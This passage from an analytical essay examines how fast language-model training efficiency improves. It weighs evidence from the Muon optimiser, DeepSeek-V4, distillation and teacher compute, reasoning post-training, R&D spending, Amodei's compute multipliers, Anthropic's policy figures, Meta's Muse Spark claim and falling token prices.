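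| Test | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.38 | 73.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.45 | 58.19 |
| Programming (average of 4) | 62.22 | 62.23 |
| Mathematics (average of 2) | 79.65 | 82.52 |
| Common sense (average of 4) | 81.89 | 82.38 |

The team took the learning rate from its existing AdamW recipe and rescaled Muon's updates to match it instead of tuning Muon separately. An undertuned baseline is therefore less likely to explain Muon's advantage here. The run also used about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, far beyond the range in which Wen and colleagues saw the gain shrink. But Khona and colleagues don't convert the improvement into a multiple of compute, so their results don't show whether the multiple is 1.1 or 2.

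Their larger test, of a 72-billion-parameter model, cannot isolate the effect of the optimiser because the batch size and batch schedule also changed. The Muon run used batches twice as large as AdamW's, and also started with small batches that grew over time. Muon did better in programming and worse in mathematics, with average scores of 80.79 and 84.04.

The team also found that AdamW gets worse at very large batch sizes, while Muon remains stable with up to 100 million tokens per batch. Large batches let a developer use more chips at once and finish sooner, but they also increase Muon's compute-equivalent gain because they make AdamW less efficient. *AdaMuon* (2025) has a similar problem. It reports a particularly large advantage for Muon on a GPT-2 model at a learning rate that made AdamW unstable, but a developer using AdamW would have chosen a lower rate.

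Muon probably saves some compute in large training runs, but the gain depends on model size, batch size and the amount of training text. A forecaster who needs a single number should use a factor between 1.1 and 2, and count it only once for each developer that switches to Muon.

### Which experiments developers publish

Both of DeepSeek's ablations tested changes that it adopted, and both showed a benefit. A report about how a model works naturally focuses on what the developer adopted, so ideas that failed are less likely to appear. Suppose a developer tests 20 changes that have no real effect, and random variation in the measured gain has a standard deviation of 2%. The best of the 20 will appear to save nearly 4% on average. If the report includes only that one, readers cannot tell it from a real improvement.

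Repeating the best experiment would remove most of this bias, and testing it at another scale would be even more useful. Khona and colleagues describe a serious problem that a small test did not reveal. The standard version of SOAP, another optimiser that works on whole matrices, caused only temporary loss spikes in a 621-million-parameter model, but training diverged at 8 billion parameters. SOAP performed well after the team changed how the optimiser uses recent gradients. A developer might have discarded the method after testing only the large model, or lost an expensive run after testing only the small one.

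### DeepSeek-V4 changes everything together

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) contains the best recent comparison between two generations of one developer's models. DeepSeek tested its V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro base models under the same conditions. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion for V3.2, but it scored higher on 17 of 24 tests, lower on six and the same on one. It did better on factual knowledge and long documents but worse on BigCodeBench, a programming test, where it scored 56.8 to V3.2's 63.9.

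DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental version of the older model, is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. V3.2-Exp therefore took only about 1.5 times as much training compute as V4-Flash, although it has nearly three times as many active parameters.

This probably understates how much DeepSeek's methods improved. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, compared with 400 for V3. That makes sense for a model meant to be cheap to run, but a larger model trained on less text would probably have performed better for the same compute.

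DeepSeek credits V4-Flash's results to better architecture, data and training together. The new models replace AdamW with Muon for most parameters, use a different attention design, and have wider connections between layers. DeepSeek says it chose Muon for faster convergence and better stability, but gives no measured speedup over AdamW when describing the optimiser. The report's most precise efficiency claim is about running the model. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations as V3.2 to generate each new token.

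Multiplying the gains from separate studies would not fill this gap. Even if the gains were independent, combining 1.1 for load balancing, 1.1 to 2 for Muon and 2 to 3 for mixture of experts would give anything from 2.4 to 6.6 times. The gains probably are not independent, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined several changes to the transformer. DeepSeek uses four methods in V4 partly to keep training stable: Muon, constraints on the connections between layers, limits on extreme values, and a different way of choosing experts. When one of these prevents a failure, the compute saved cannot be counted again as a gain from another.

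DeepSeek could measure the combined gain by training models with the V3 and V4 recipes at several small compute budgets. Even two runs the size of its smaller V3 ablations, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, would together take only 0.4% of V4-Pro's pre-training compute.

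## Compute that the reports leave out

The compute figures in developers' reports, and most outside estimates, cover the final training run of a single model. Developers may also have used compute on a larger model to teach it, long post-training, and many experiments and abandoned runs. The finished model may also use far more compute than an older one to answer the same question.

Leaving this compute out biases an efficiency estimate only if the missing share is larger for one model than for the other. If an estimate counts compute C for a model and misses a further hC, then

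true gain = apparent gain × (1 + h_old) / (1 + h_new)

Suppose a new model appears to be 10 times as efficient as an old one. If the new model took twice as much compute as the estimate counts, and the old model's count is complete, the true gain is only 5 times. If both models took twice as much as the estimate counts, the true gain is still 10 times.

The benchmark studies all use Epoch AI's compute estimates, which leave out some of the compute used to develop a model. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the estimates count pre-training and post-training compute but exclude other uses, such as generating synthetic training data. In practice, they often omit post-training compute too.

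### What a teacher contributes

In distillation's original form, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible token. The student minimises

−Σ t_i ln s_i

where t_i is the teacher's probability for token i and s_i is the student's. Ordinary text shows a model only which token came next. The teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have fitted, and how well, so the student learns more from each example. Many people now also use "distillation" for training on text that a stronger model has written, which doesn't require access to its probabilities.

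DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, is the usual example of how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI says it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Taken at face value, that is a 33-fold reduction from one technique, and a dataset that treated DistilBERT as an ordinary model would record the reduction as efficiency progress.

The claim that DistilBERT used 3% of BERT's training compute is probably wrong. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports training on 8 Nvidia V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip hours, but gives no figure for BERT. It compares this only with RoBERTa, a different model, which took 1,024 V100s for a day, or 24,576 chip hours. DistilBERT used 2.9% of that, which suggests that someone mistook RoBERTa's compute for BERT's. DistilBERT has 60% as many parameters as BERT, so to use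 3% of BERT's compute it would have had to train on only about a twentieth as many tokens.

The claim that DistilBERT keeps 97% of BERT's performance is correct, but it makes the two models look closer than they are. It compares their average scores on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, where DistilBERT got 77.0 and BERT got 79.5. By the same measure, ELMo, an older and much weaker model that got 68.7, keeps 86% of BERT's performance.

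DistilBERT also reused some of its teacher's training directly, because Sanh and colleagues initialized it with the weights from every second layer of BERT. Random initialization lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points, more than removing any one part of the training objective did.

A full account of a distilled model's compute would include training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce probabilities for the student. For example, training DistilBERT takes about 6 × 66 million operations per token, and running BERT on the same token adds about 2 × 110 million, or 56% more. Including all of BERT's training eliminates the saving, because the total then exceeds the compute used to train BERT alone.

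### Teachers behind recent models

Some developers disclose their teacher models. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI notes that one of the smaller models, Maverick, was "codistilled", meaning that it was trained at the same time as Behemoth. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth's open release, so a dataset of open-weight models could include the smaller models but not Behemoth.

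Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same approach. The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training. The smaller ones learned from them instead, which took a tenth of the GPU hours and gave better results than reinforcement learning. In Alibaba's later *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the student first trains on its teachers' answers, then on answers it generates itself.

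Developers also used older models to generate pre-training data. Alibaba used its Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen3's 36-trillion-token dataset. If the 72-billion-parameter version generated them, each trillion tokens took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the small Qwen3-30B-A3B, though all the Qwen3 models share the text, so only part of that compute should be attributed to this model. Microsoft's phi-4 relied unusually heavily on synthetic text, and Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about 25% of the pre-training compute.

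Part of DeepSeek-V3's post-training used a teacher model, an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. The 5,000 chip hours that DeepSeek reports for V3's post-training are therefore a poor measure of the compute it took to develop the abilities V3 gained at that stage.

Other cases are in dispute. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), guesses at 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would put even 10 million exchanges at 100 billion tokens. But the accusation comes from a competitor, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how many MiniMax trained on or how much they helped.

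*DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an earlier allegation against DeepSeek. Microsoft researchers had reportedly detected suspicious data extraction through OpenAI accounts that may be linked to the company. The group says only what would follow if the reports are true.

Evidence from the models' own behaviour is weak too. Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-generated text, which is now common on the web. Some analysts look for telltale words and phrases, and one could conclude from these that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google Gemini's. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

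How much a teacher saves depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (37 billion active parameters) | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 83.9 | 33.8 |

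Epoch AI estimates that this saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude on MATH. It guesses that the saving for broad capabilities is several times, which seems reasonable given how fast the GPQA scores fall.

However, the largest student took a lot of compute in total. Training its 32 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens takes only about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, but pre-training the model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP if Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens, as it did for the 72-billion-parameter version. Epoch AI estimates that R1 itself took 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

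### An elevenfold saving with the teacher included

Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about an eleventh of the training compute, by Scher's estimate. That fraction excludes the compute used to train a teacher model, and a natural one to count is Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B. The flagship has 22 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The table adds different shares of this compute to Qwen3-30B-A3B's 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and compares each total with Qwen2.5-72B's 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

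| Share of teacher's compute included | Total for the new model (FLOP) | Saving | Annual rate over 7.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 × 10^23 | 11 times | 46 |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.9 times | 22 |
| 25% | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.4 times | 11 |
| 50% | 3.2 × 10^24 | 2.7 times | 5 |
| All | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.6 times | 2 |

The annual rate ranges from 46 to 2, depending on how much of the teacher's compute is counted. Counting all of it is too much, because the teacher was Alibaba's flagship, which the company also used to teach other models and released as a product. Nor should the whole saving be attributed to the teacher, since the two base models performed about equally well before post-training. The table also leaves out any help the older model may have had from other models.

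The first row gives the additional compute needed by a developer that already has the teacher. A developer starting with nothing would also have to train the teacher, so the last row is closer to the total compute it would need.

### Whether distilled models belong in the data

*Rosetta Stone* excludes distilled models from its main analysis because a teacher model or a large amount of synthetic data obscures the relationship between a model's capability and the compute used in its own final training run. Scher, in his analysis for MIRI, calls the exclusion unprincipled. He argues that developers will normally use existing models to help build new ones, so a measure of catch-up progress should include that benefit.

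Distilled models are also hard to exclude, because developers often don't say whether they distilled a model and there is no obvious threshold for how much synthetic data is too much. The Rosetta Stone paper suggests that even OpenAI's o3, one of the most capable models of its time, might have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

When the team put the distilled models back, its central estimate fell from about 6 times a year to about 5. This suggests the dispute hardly matters for the team's main method, which tracks the most capable models at each date. Distilled models rarely affect that trend because they are usually smaller and take less compute to train than the leading models. They matter much more to Scher's estimate, because he looks for the model that reached each score with the least compute.

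Scher is right about catch-up progress as long as developers can keep using stronger models as teachers. He acknowledges that this may not last, and mentions a report that Anthropic cut off access to Claude for OpenAI's employees. If leading companies kept their best models to themselves, others would catch up more slowly than they did from 2023 to 2025.

The exclusion makes more sense for frontier progress because distillation doesn't let a developer reach new capabilities with the same compute, as Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter.

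### Post-training

Post-training used to take so little compute that leaving it out barely changed the total. Pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models changed this because they learn by attempting large numbers of problems, and every attempt takes compute.

Reinforcement learning raised the score of R1-Zero, an experimental DeepSeek model, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71% in 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. Including that extra fifth would reduce an apparent tenfold efficiency gain only to 8.3-fold, and the correction would be even smaller if the estimate is too high.

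For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the base model. Scher believes the figure was below 10% for the vast majority of models in his data. Missing post-training compute therefore probably explains little of the fast progress he estimated, but it could bias later estimates much more. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If a newer model used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, leaving post-training out of its total would make a fivefold efficiency gain look tenfold.

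Post-training has produced large gains for the compute it uses. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey found that individual techniques usually gave compute-equivalent gains of 5 to 30 times, though the gains varied enormously between tasks. If pre-training efficiency improves threefold a year, it would take about one and a half to three years to produce gains of that size. The survey predates reasoning models, so its figures are more useful as history than as a guide to what current techniques add.

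Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, made a similar estimate for early reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the compute of the model that the reasoning model was probably built on.

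The gain from GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, to o1 was about 9 times on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Estimates from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

These pairs are partly guesswork, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has confirmed which model it started from. The fitted curve also includes the effect of better training methods in the effect of compute, so it understates the gain from reasoning. But Ho and Berg based their estimate on mathematics and science tests, where reasoning helps most. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement.

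Spread over two years, a tenfold gain multiplies the annual rate by about 3.2. Some of the difference between the older estimate of 3 times a year and the faster rates since 2023 could therefore come from this single change, which developers can't repeat.

### Longer answers

Part of the tenfold gain comes from reasoning models using more compute for each answer, so that part isn't a saving. Ho and Berg separated this effect from that of training by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so each accounts for roughly a threefold gain.

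Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20.

The extra compute a reasoning model uses to answer questions can cancel the saving in training if people use the model enough. Suppose a reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP less to train than an equally capable model that answers directly, but writes 10,000 more tokens per answer. Each answer then takes about 7 × 10^14 additional operations, which cancel the saving after about 40 billion answers. A research group would never generate that many, but a product that gave a billion answers a day would do so in about 40 days.

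Scher doesn't think this matters much for judging dangerous capabilities. He cites a study in which language models produced working cybersecurity exploits for about $24 each, which many attackers could easily afford. The critic who questioned his catch-up estimate replied that the cost of running a model does matter for the hardest economically valuable tasks. The critic argued that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of a capability, but no longer is when a developer can use less compute for training and more for each answer.

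*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required models that cost more to use.

Adding inference to the comparison isn't straightforward either. In Scher's Qwen example, the new model wrote about seven times as many tokens as the old one, and the tests cost about 11 times as much to run. But the new model has only 3 billion active parameters, so it did less than a third as many operations, assuming the usual two per parameter for each token. Prices include profit margins and the cost of memory, while this count of operations leaves out the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the answer. The new model looks better on training compute alone than on price, and would look even better on a count of inference operations.

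### Experiments and failed runs

The best-known cost figure for a recent model is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in its technical report that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data.

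The experiments behind a model can cost far more than its final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so part of it was a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion as one year's share of research compute costs spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024.

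The estimate for final runs is even less certain because it depends heavily on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and the high ones give $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure would leave most of the $5 billion for everything else.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their research and development spending when they sold shares to the public:

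| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, V3's $5.6 million would imply total compute spending of roughly $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, since the percentages cover all of a company's models over about a year and measure money instead of operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

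This omission could bias an efficiency estimate in either direction. If final runs are 10% of total compute for both the old model and the new one, an apparent tenfold gain is correct. If the share fell from 20% to 10%, the true gain is fivefold, and if it rose from 10% to 20%, the true gain is twentyfold.

A company that is catching up might spend a higher share on final runs, because it can copy what worked elsewhere and skip many of the failures. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, since about 40% of its final-run spending went on a video model whose cost Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the final runs of all its video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but that calculation still includes those models' experiments in the total.

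## Closed developers' stated gains, estimated compute and prices

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter or token counts of their best models, so outsiders cannot apply the 6ND formula to them. But closed developers occasionally say how fast their methods are improving, and they all publish prices.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

The best-known figure is from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that progress was running at "maybe ~4x/year". He describes this progress as a stream of "compute multipliers". With a 2x multiplier, a developer can spend $5 million to reach a score on a coding task that used to cost $10 million. According to Amodei, every leading company often finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and once in a while about 10x. One 2x multiplier and four of 1.2x would together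 give about 4x, if each kept its full effect when combined with the others.

It is hard to tell what the 4x measures. Amodei starts from 1.68x a year, the rate implied by Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, and credits it to a paper his team published in 2020. He says progress has probably sped up a lot since then, and that the old figure left out "efficiency and hardware". His examples are in dollars, and he counts software that makes better use of a chip as a multiplier. If his 4x also includes cheaper hardware, and operations per dollar rise by 30% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the remaining gain is about 3.1x. The figure seems to exclude reasoning training, since Amodei treats it separately as a new kind of scaling.

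Amodei used the 4x to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train but not surprisingly so. He says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older but was still worse by perhaps a factor of 2 on the scaling curve. DeepSeek put V3's cost at $5.6 million. If Sonnet cost $20 million to $50 million, V3 was 1.8 to 4.5 times cheaper at equal performance. Over 7 to 10 months, that is a rate of 2 to 13 times a year, which is consistent with 4x but only weak evidence for it. Amodei was also arguing that DeepSeek's success was no reason to relax export controls on chips, and a fast normal trend helps that argument.

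### Counting the same software twice

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suspects that the 4x is largely "confused double-counting". Suppose a developer's training runs achieve 60% utilisation. The developer doubles its chips, but the larger cluster spends more time moving data, and utilisation falls to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and restore utilisation to 60%.

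The engineers have made the cluster 1.5 times as fast, and the company may well record this as a 1.5x compute multiplier. But the new cluster has twice as many chips as the old one at the same utilisation, so it does exactly twice as many operations. Multiplying the twofold growth in compute by 1.5 gives a threefold rise in effective compute, when the true rise is twofold.

Byrnes gives a similar example with number formats. A developer buys chips that do arithmetic faster with fewer bits, and its staff work out how to train on them without losing much quality. An outsider has already counted the saving as a hardware improvement, since the new chips have a higher peak speed per dollar.

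Real gains from this sort of work eventually run out, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't have less than one bit, but double-counted gains can keep accumulating as long as developers build new clusters. Restoring utilisation from 40% to 60% five times would produce an apparent gain of 7.6 times, even though utilisation would end no higher than it was before it first fell.

Byrnes began to suspect double counting because 4x a year for seven years comes to about 16,000x, and he could not find innovations that together came close to that. Several people replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which could be faster than in the past because many more researchers now work on the problem. If the rate had climbed steadily from 1.68x to 4x a year over those seven years, the total would be about 800x. Byrnes doubts the rate changed so much, since there were presumably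 more easy improvements left to find in 2020. He thinks Amodei's description implies a total of at least 3,000x.

Another reply was that compute multipliers obviously include better data. FineWeb-Edu, for example, comes from an automated filter, so it is partly an algorithmic achievement. Byrnes accepts that the multipliers may include better data but doesn't think Amodei's wording suggests it.

Others questioned whether software and hardware gains can be separated. A new chip reaches its rated speed only when someone rewrites the software to use its new features, so both contribute to the gain. This is a fair point about attribution, but the gain should still be counted only once.

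One commenter listed the utilisation of well-known training runs, which rose from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024 and was 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The commenter says an AI model wrote most of the comment, though the figure for Llama 3.1 matches Meta's. If the list is roughly right, years of work on utilisation have mostly kept it from falling as clusters grew. That supports Byrnes, because a company could have recorded many multipliers from this work without its utilisation rising much.

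His objection applies to gains measured in dollars or chip time. It doesn't affect estimates based on 6ND, because the number of operations is the same whatever the utilisation. A current rate of 4x is also possible without double counting, since the Rosetta Stone paper counts operations and gets about 6x. Without knowing how Anthropic keeps its records, nobody can say whether the double counting happened.

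### The figures in Anthropic's safety policy

People also cite a rate of 3 times a year from Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) estimates that the effective compute of the most capable models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. A footnote gives the calculation:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithmic efficiency) × 3 (post-training enhancements) ≈ 35

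The 3 is labelled an "informal estimate" and covers only post-training. According to the footnote, the 2.8 comes from Epoch AI's summary of Ho and colleagues' perplexity study, so it isn't Anthropic's own measurement and adds no evidence for that study's rate.

Together, the two efficiency factors give an 8.4-fold gain per year. The post-training factor alone would compound to more than 700-fold over six years, a large gain for a period mostly before ChatGPT. Anthropic had no good way to check the post-training factor. The same policy required a new assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic explained that it used calendar time because it did "not yet have a metric" for their effect.

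The policy used these guesses to define a dramatic acceleration in AI research as two average years of progress in one year, or 35² ≈ 1,000-fold growth in effective compute. If post-training had contributed a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3, the threshold would have been about 300-fold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also mentions a threefold rise in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency, but these figures are hypothetical, not measurements. It uses them to explain that doubling a 9-fold rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth in a year.

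### Meta's tenfold claim

In April 2026, Meta announced a closed model in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) and said it had spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training, with changes to architecture, optimisation and data curation. To measure the gain, Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe, fitted a scaling law to them, and compared the training FLOP needed to reach a set level of performance. It says the new recipe needs "over an order of magnitude less compute" than Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model.

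The stated gain over Maverick is a compute-equivalent gain, measured in operations by a company that knows exactly how much compute it used, so double counting of utilisation is not a problem. Maverick came out a year earlier, so at face value the gain is at least 10 times a year.

But the text of Meta's announcement doesn't name the measure of performance or give the numbers behind the comparison. If the small models were much smaller than Maverick, the result depends on extrapolating their curve, and an outsider can't tell how far. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta also didn't disclose Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods, so outsiders can't check the claim with 6ND, as they could with Llama 3.1.

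The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Llama 3.1 405B was far less efficient than DeepSeek-V3, so a large part of any improvement at Meta could have come from catching up with better recipes elsewhere. If Meta trained Maverick for longer than was efficient so that it would be cheap to run, as it did with its small Llama 3 models, Maverick's training compute would also be easy to beat. Meta says the new recipe is "significantly more efficient" than the leading base models available for comparison, but gives no number. A smaller gain over the best of those models would be more informative than a tenfold gain over Maverick.

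The tenfold claim concerns pre-training, but VentureBeat credited the saving to "thought compression", in which Meta penalises the model during reinforcement learning for thinking too long. Meta describes this technique as a way to solve problems with fewer tokens when people use the model.

### Estimating what a closed developer spent

For a model with no published parameter or token count, outsiders can try to estimate the size of the computer:

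training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed × utilisation

In its cost estimate for GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, these figures give 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Uncertainty about utilisation would widen this 4.6-fold range.

A stated cost can replace the chip count in a compute estimate. If Amodei's "few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet means $20 million to $50 million, it would buy 10 to 25 million chip hours at $2 an hour. At the average speed of Meta's and DeepSeek's chips, that is 1.2 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But Amodei doesn't say what the cost includes or which chips Anthropic used.

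Researchers who fill the remaining gaps by assuming that a better model took more compute are assuming the relationship they are trying to measure. A better model can also take less compute. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 is the better model. A developer can achieve this by starting from a smaller base model and putting more work into post-training.

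GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are good evidence that better models don't always need more training compute, but comparing them can't provide a rate of progress. If GPT-5 took 10^26 FLOP, the saving compared with GPT-4.5 would be 1.1 to 4.9 times over five months, or 1.2 to 36 times a year. Unlike GPT-4.5, GPT-5 also reasons at length before answering. If GPT-4.5 helped to train later models, as the Rosetta Stone paper suggests it may have done for o3, part of its compute should also be counted towards GPT-5.

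Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence, so researchers can leave out the most speculative ones. But Scher's rates still varied enormously when he used only the "confident" estimates. Keeping only those also removes most of the closed models, which are the ones at the frontier.

### From falling prices to an efficiency estimate

Closed developers publish their prices even when they don't disclose compute. *The Price of Progress* uses these prices to estimate how quickly AI models are becoming cheaper to run. It multiplies archived token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gives the cost of running the whole benchmark, so a model that writes very long answers looks expensive even if each token is cheap.

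They then fitted

ln(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date

The logit, ln(s/(1 − s)) for a score s, stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where scores can't move much further. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at a fixed score, so the cost falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) each year. In the main analysis, the team dropped any model if an earlier one had a higher score and a lower cost.

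To estimate algorithmic efficiency from prices, the team first restricted the data to open-weight models. Any hosting company can offer them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them, whereas a closed developer can cut prices by accepting a lower profit margin. The team then multiplied by 0.7 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Annual fall in the cost of a fixed score (90% interval) | GPQA Diamond | Practice AIME papers |
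|---|---|---|
| All models on the frontier | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 times (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7 times (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Open-weight models, hardware removed | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 times (1.4 to 7.9) |

The paper's headline estimate, a factor of about 3 a year, comes from the last row. For a third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, there were only 13 frontier models. The cost fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

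The hardware adjustment is slightly doubtful. The team treats hardware costs as falling by 30% a year, but the title of the source it cites puts the improvement in performance per dollar at around 30%. If so, the team should divide by 1.3, which gives 3.5 and 3.6 times a year. The difference is tiny compared with the intervals.

Limiting the data to frontier models has a much larger effect. When the team included every open-weight model, the hardware-adjusted rate was 1.9 times a year on the AIME papers and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. A rate below 1 would mean that a given score became more expensive. The team attributes this to developers having other goals, such as speed or abilities these tests don't measure, which makes many models poor value on any one benchmark. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the rate of 3 times a year describes the best-value models on two tests, not open-weight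 models in general.

Costs also fell at different rates for different levels of ability. Across all models, the cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold.

### A slower fall across the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale, in much the same way as the Rosetta Stone paper, and fitted

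ln(price per token) = α + β × capability + an effect for each month

The month effects measure how prices changed at constant capability. Prices fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

Measured model by model, prices fell only 7% a year, because companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline in the index came from rising capability. Half of that decline occurred in two months, when the data first included models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

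Zhu averages over all the models on sale, including the poor-value ones that the main analysis in *The Price of Progress* leaves out. That explains some of the gap between 1.7 and 5 to 10 times a year, but probably not all. Even the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level. The sample of models may matter more. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, the same kind of index fell 7-fold a year, and 21-fold when Zhu weighted the models by usage.

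Zhu's check of the capability scale shows that two scales can rank models almost identically and still imply very different rates of progress. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the scale behaved differently for models from different years, which could be a sign of contamination. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998). But when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value, removing the six benchmarks reduced the annual fall in log price from 0.89 to 0.38, or from a factor of 2.4 to 1.5. The price calculation and the Rosetta Stone calculation of compute efficiency both depend on the distances between models as well as their order, so the compute estimates could be similarly sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.

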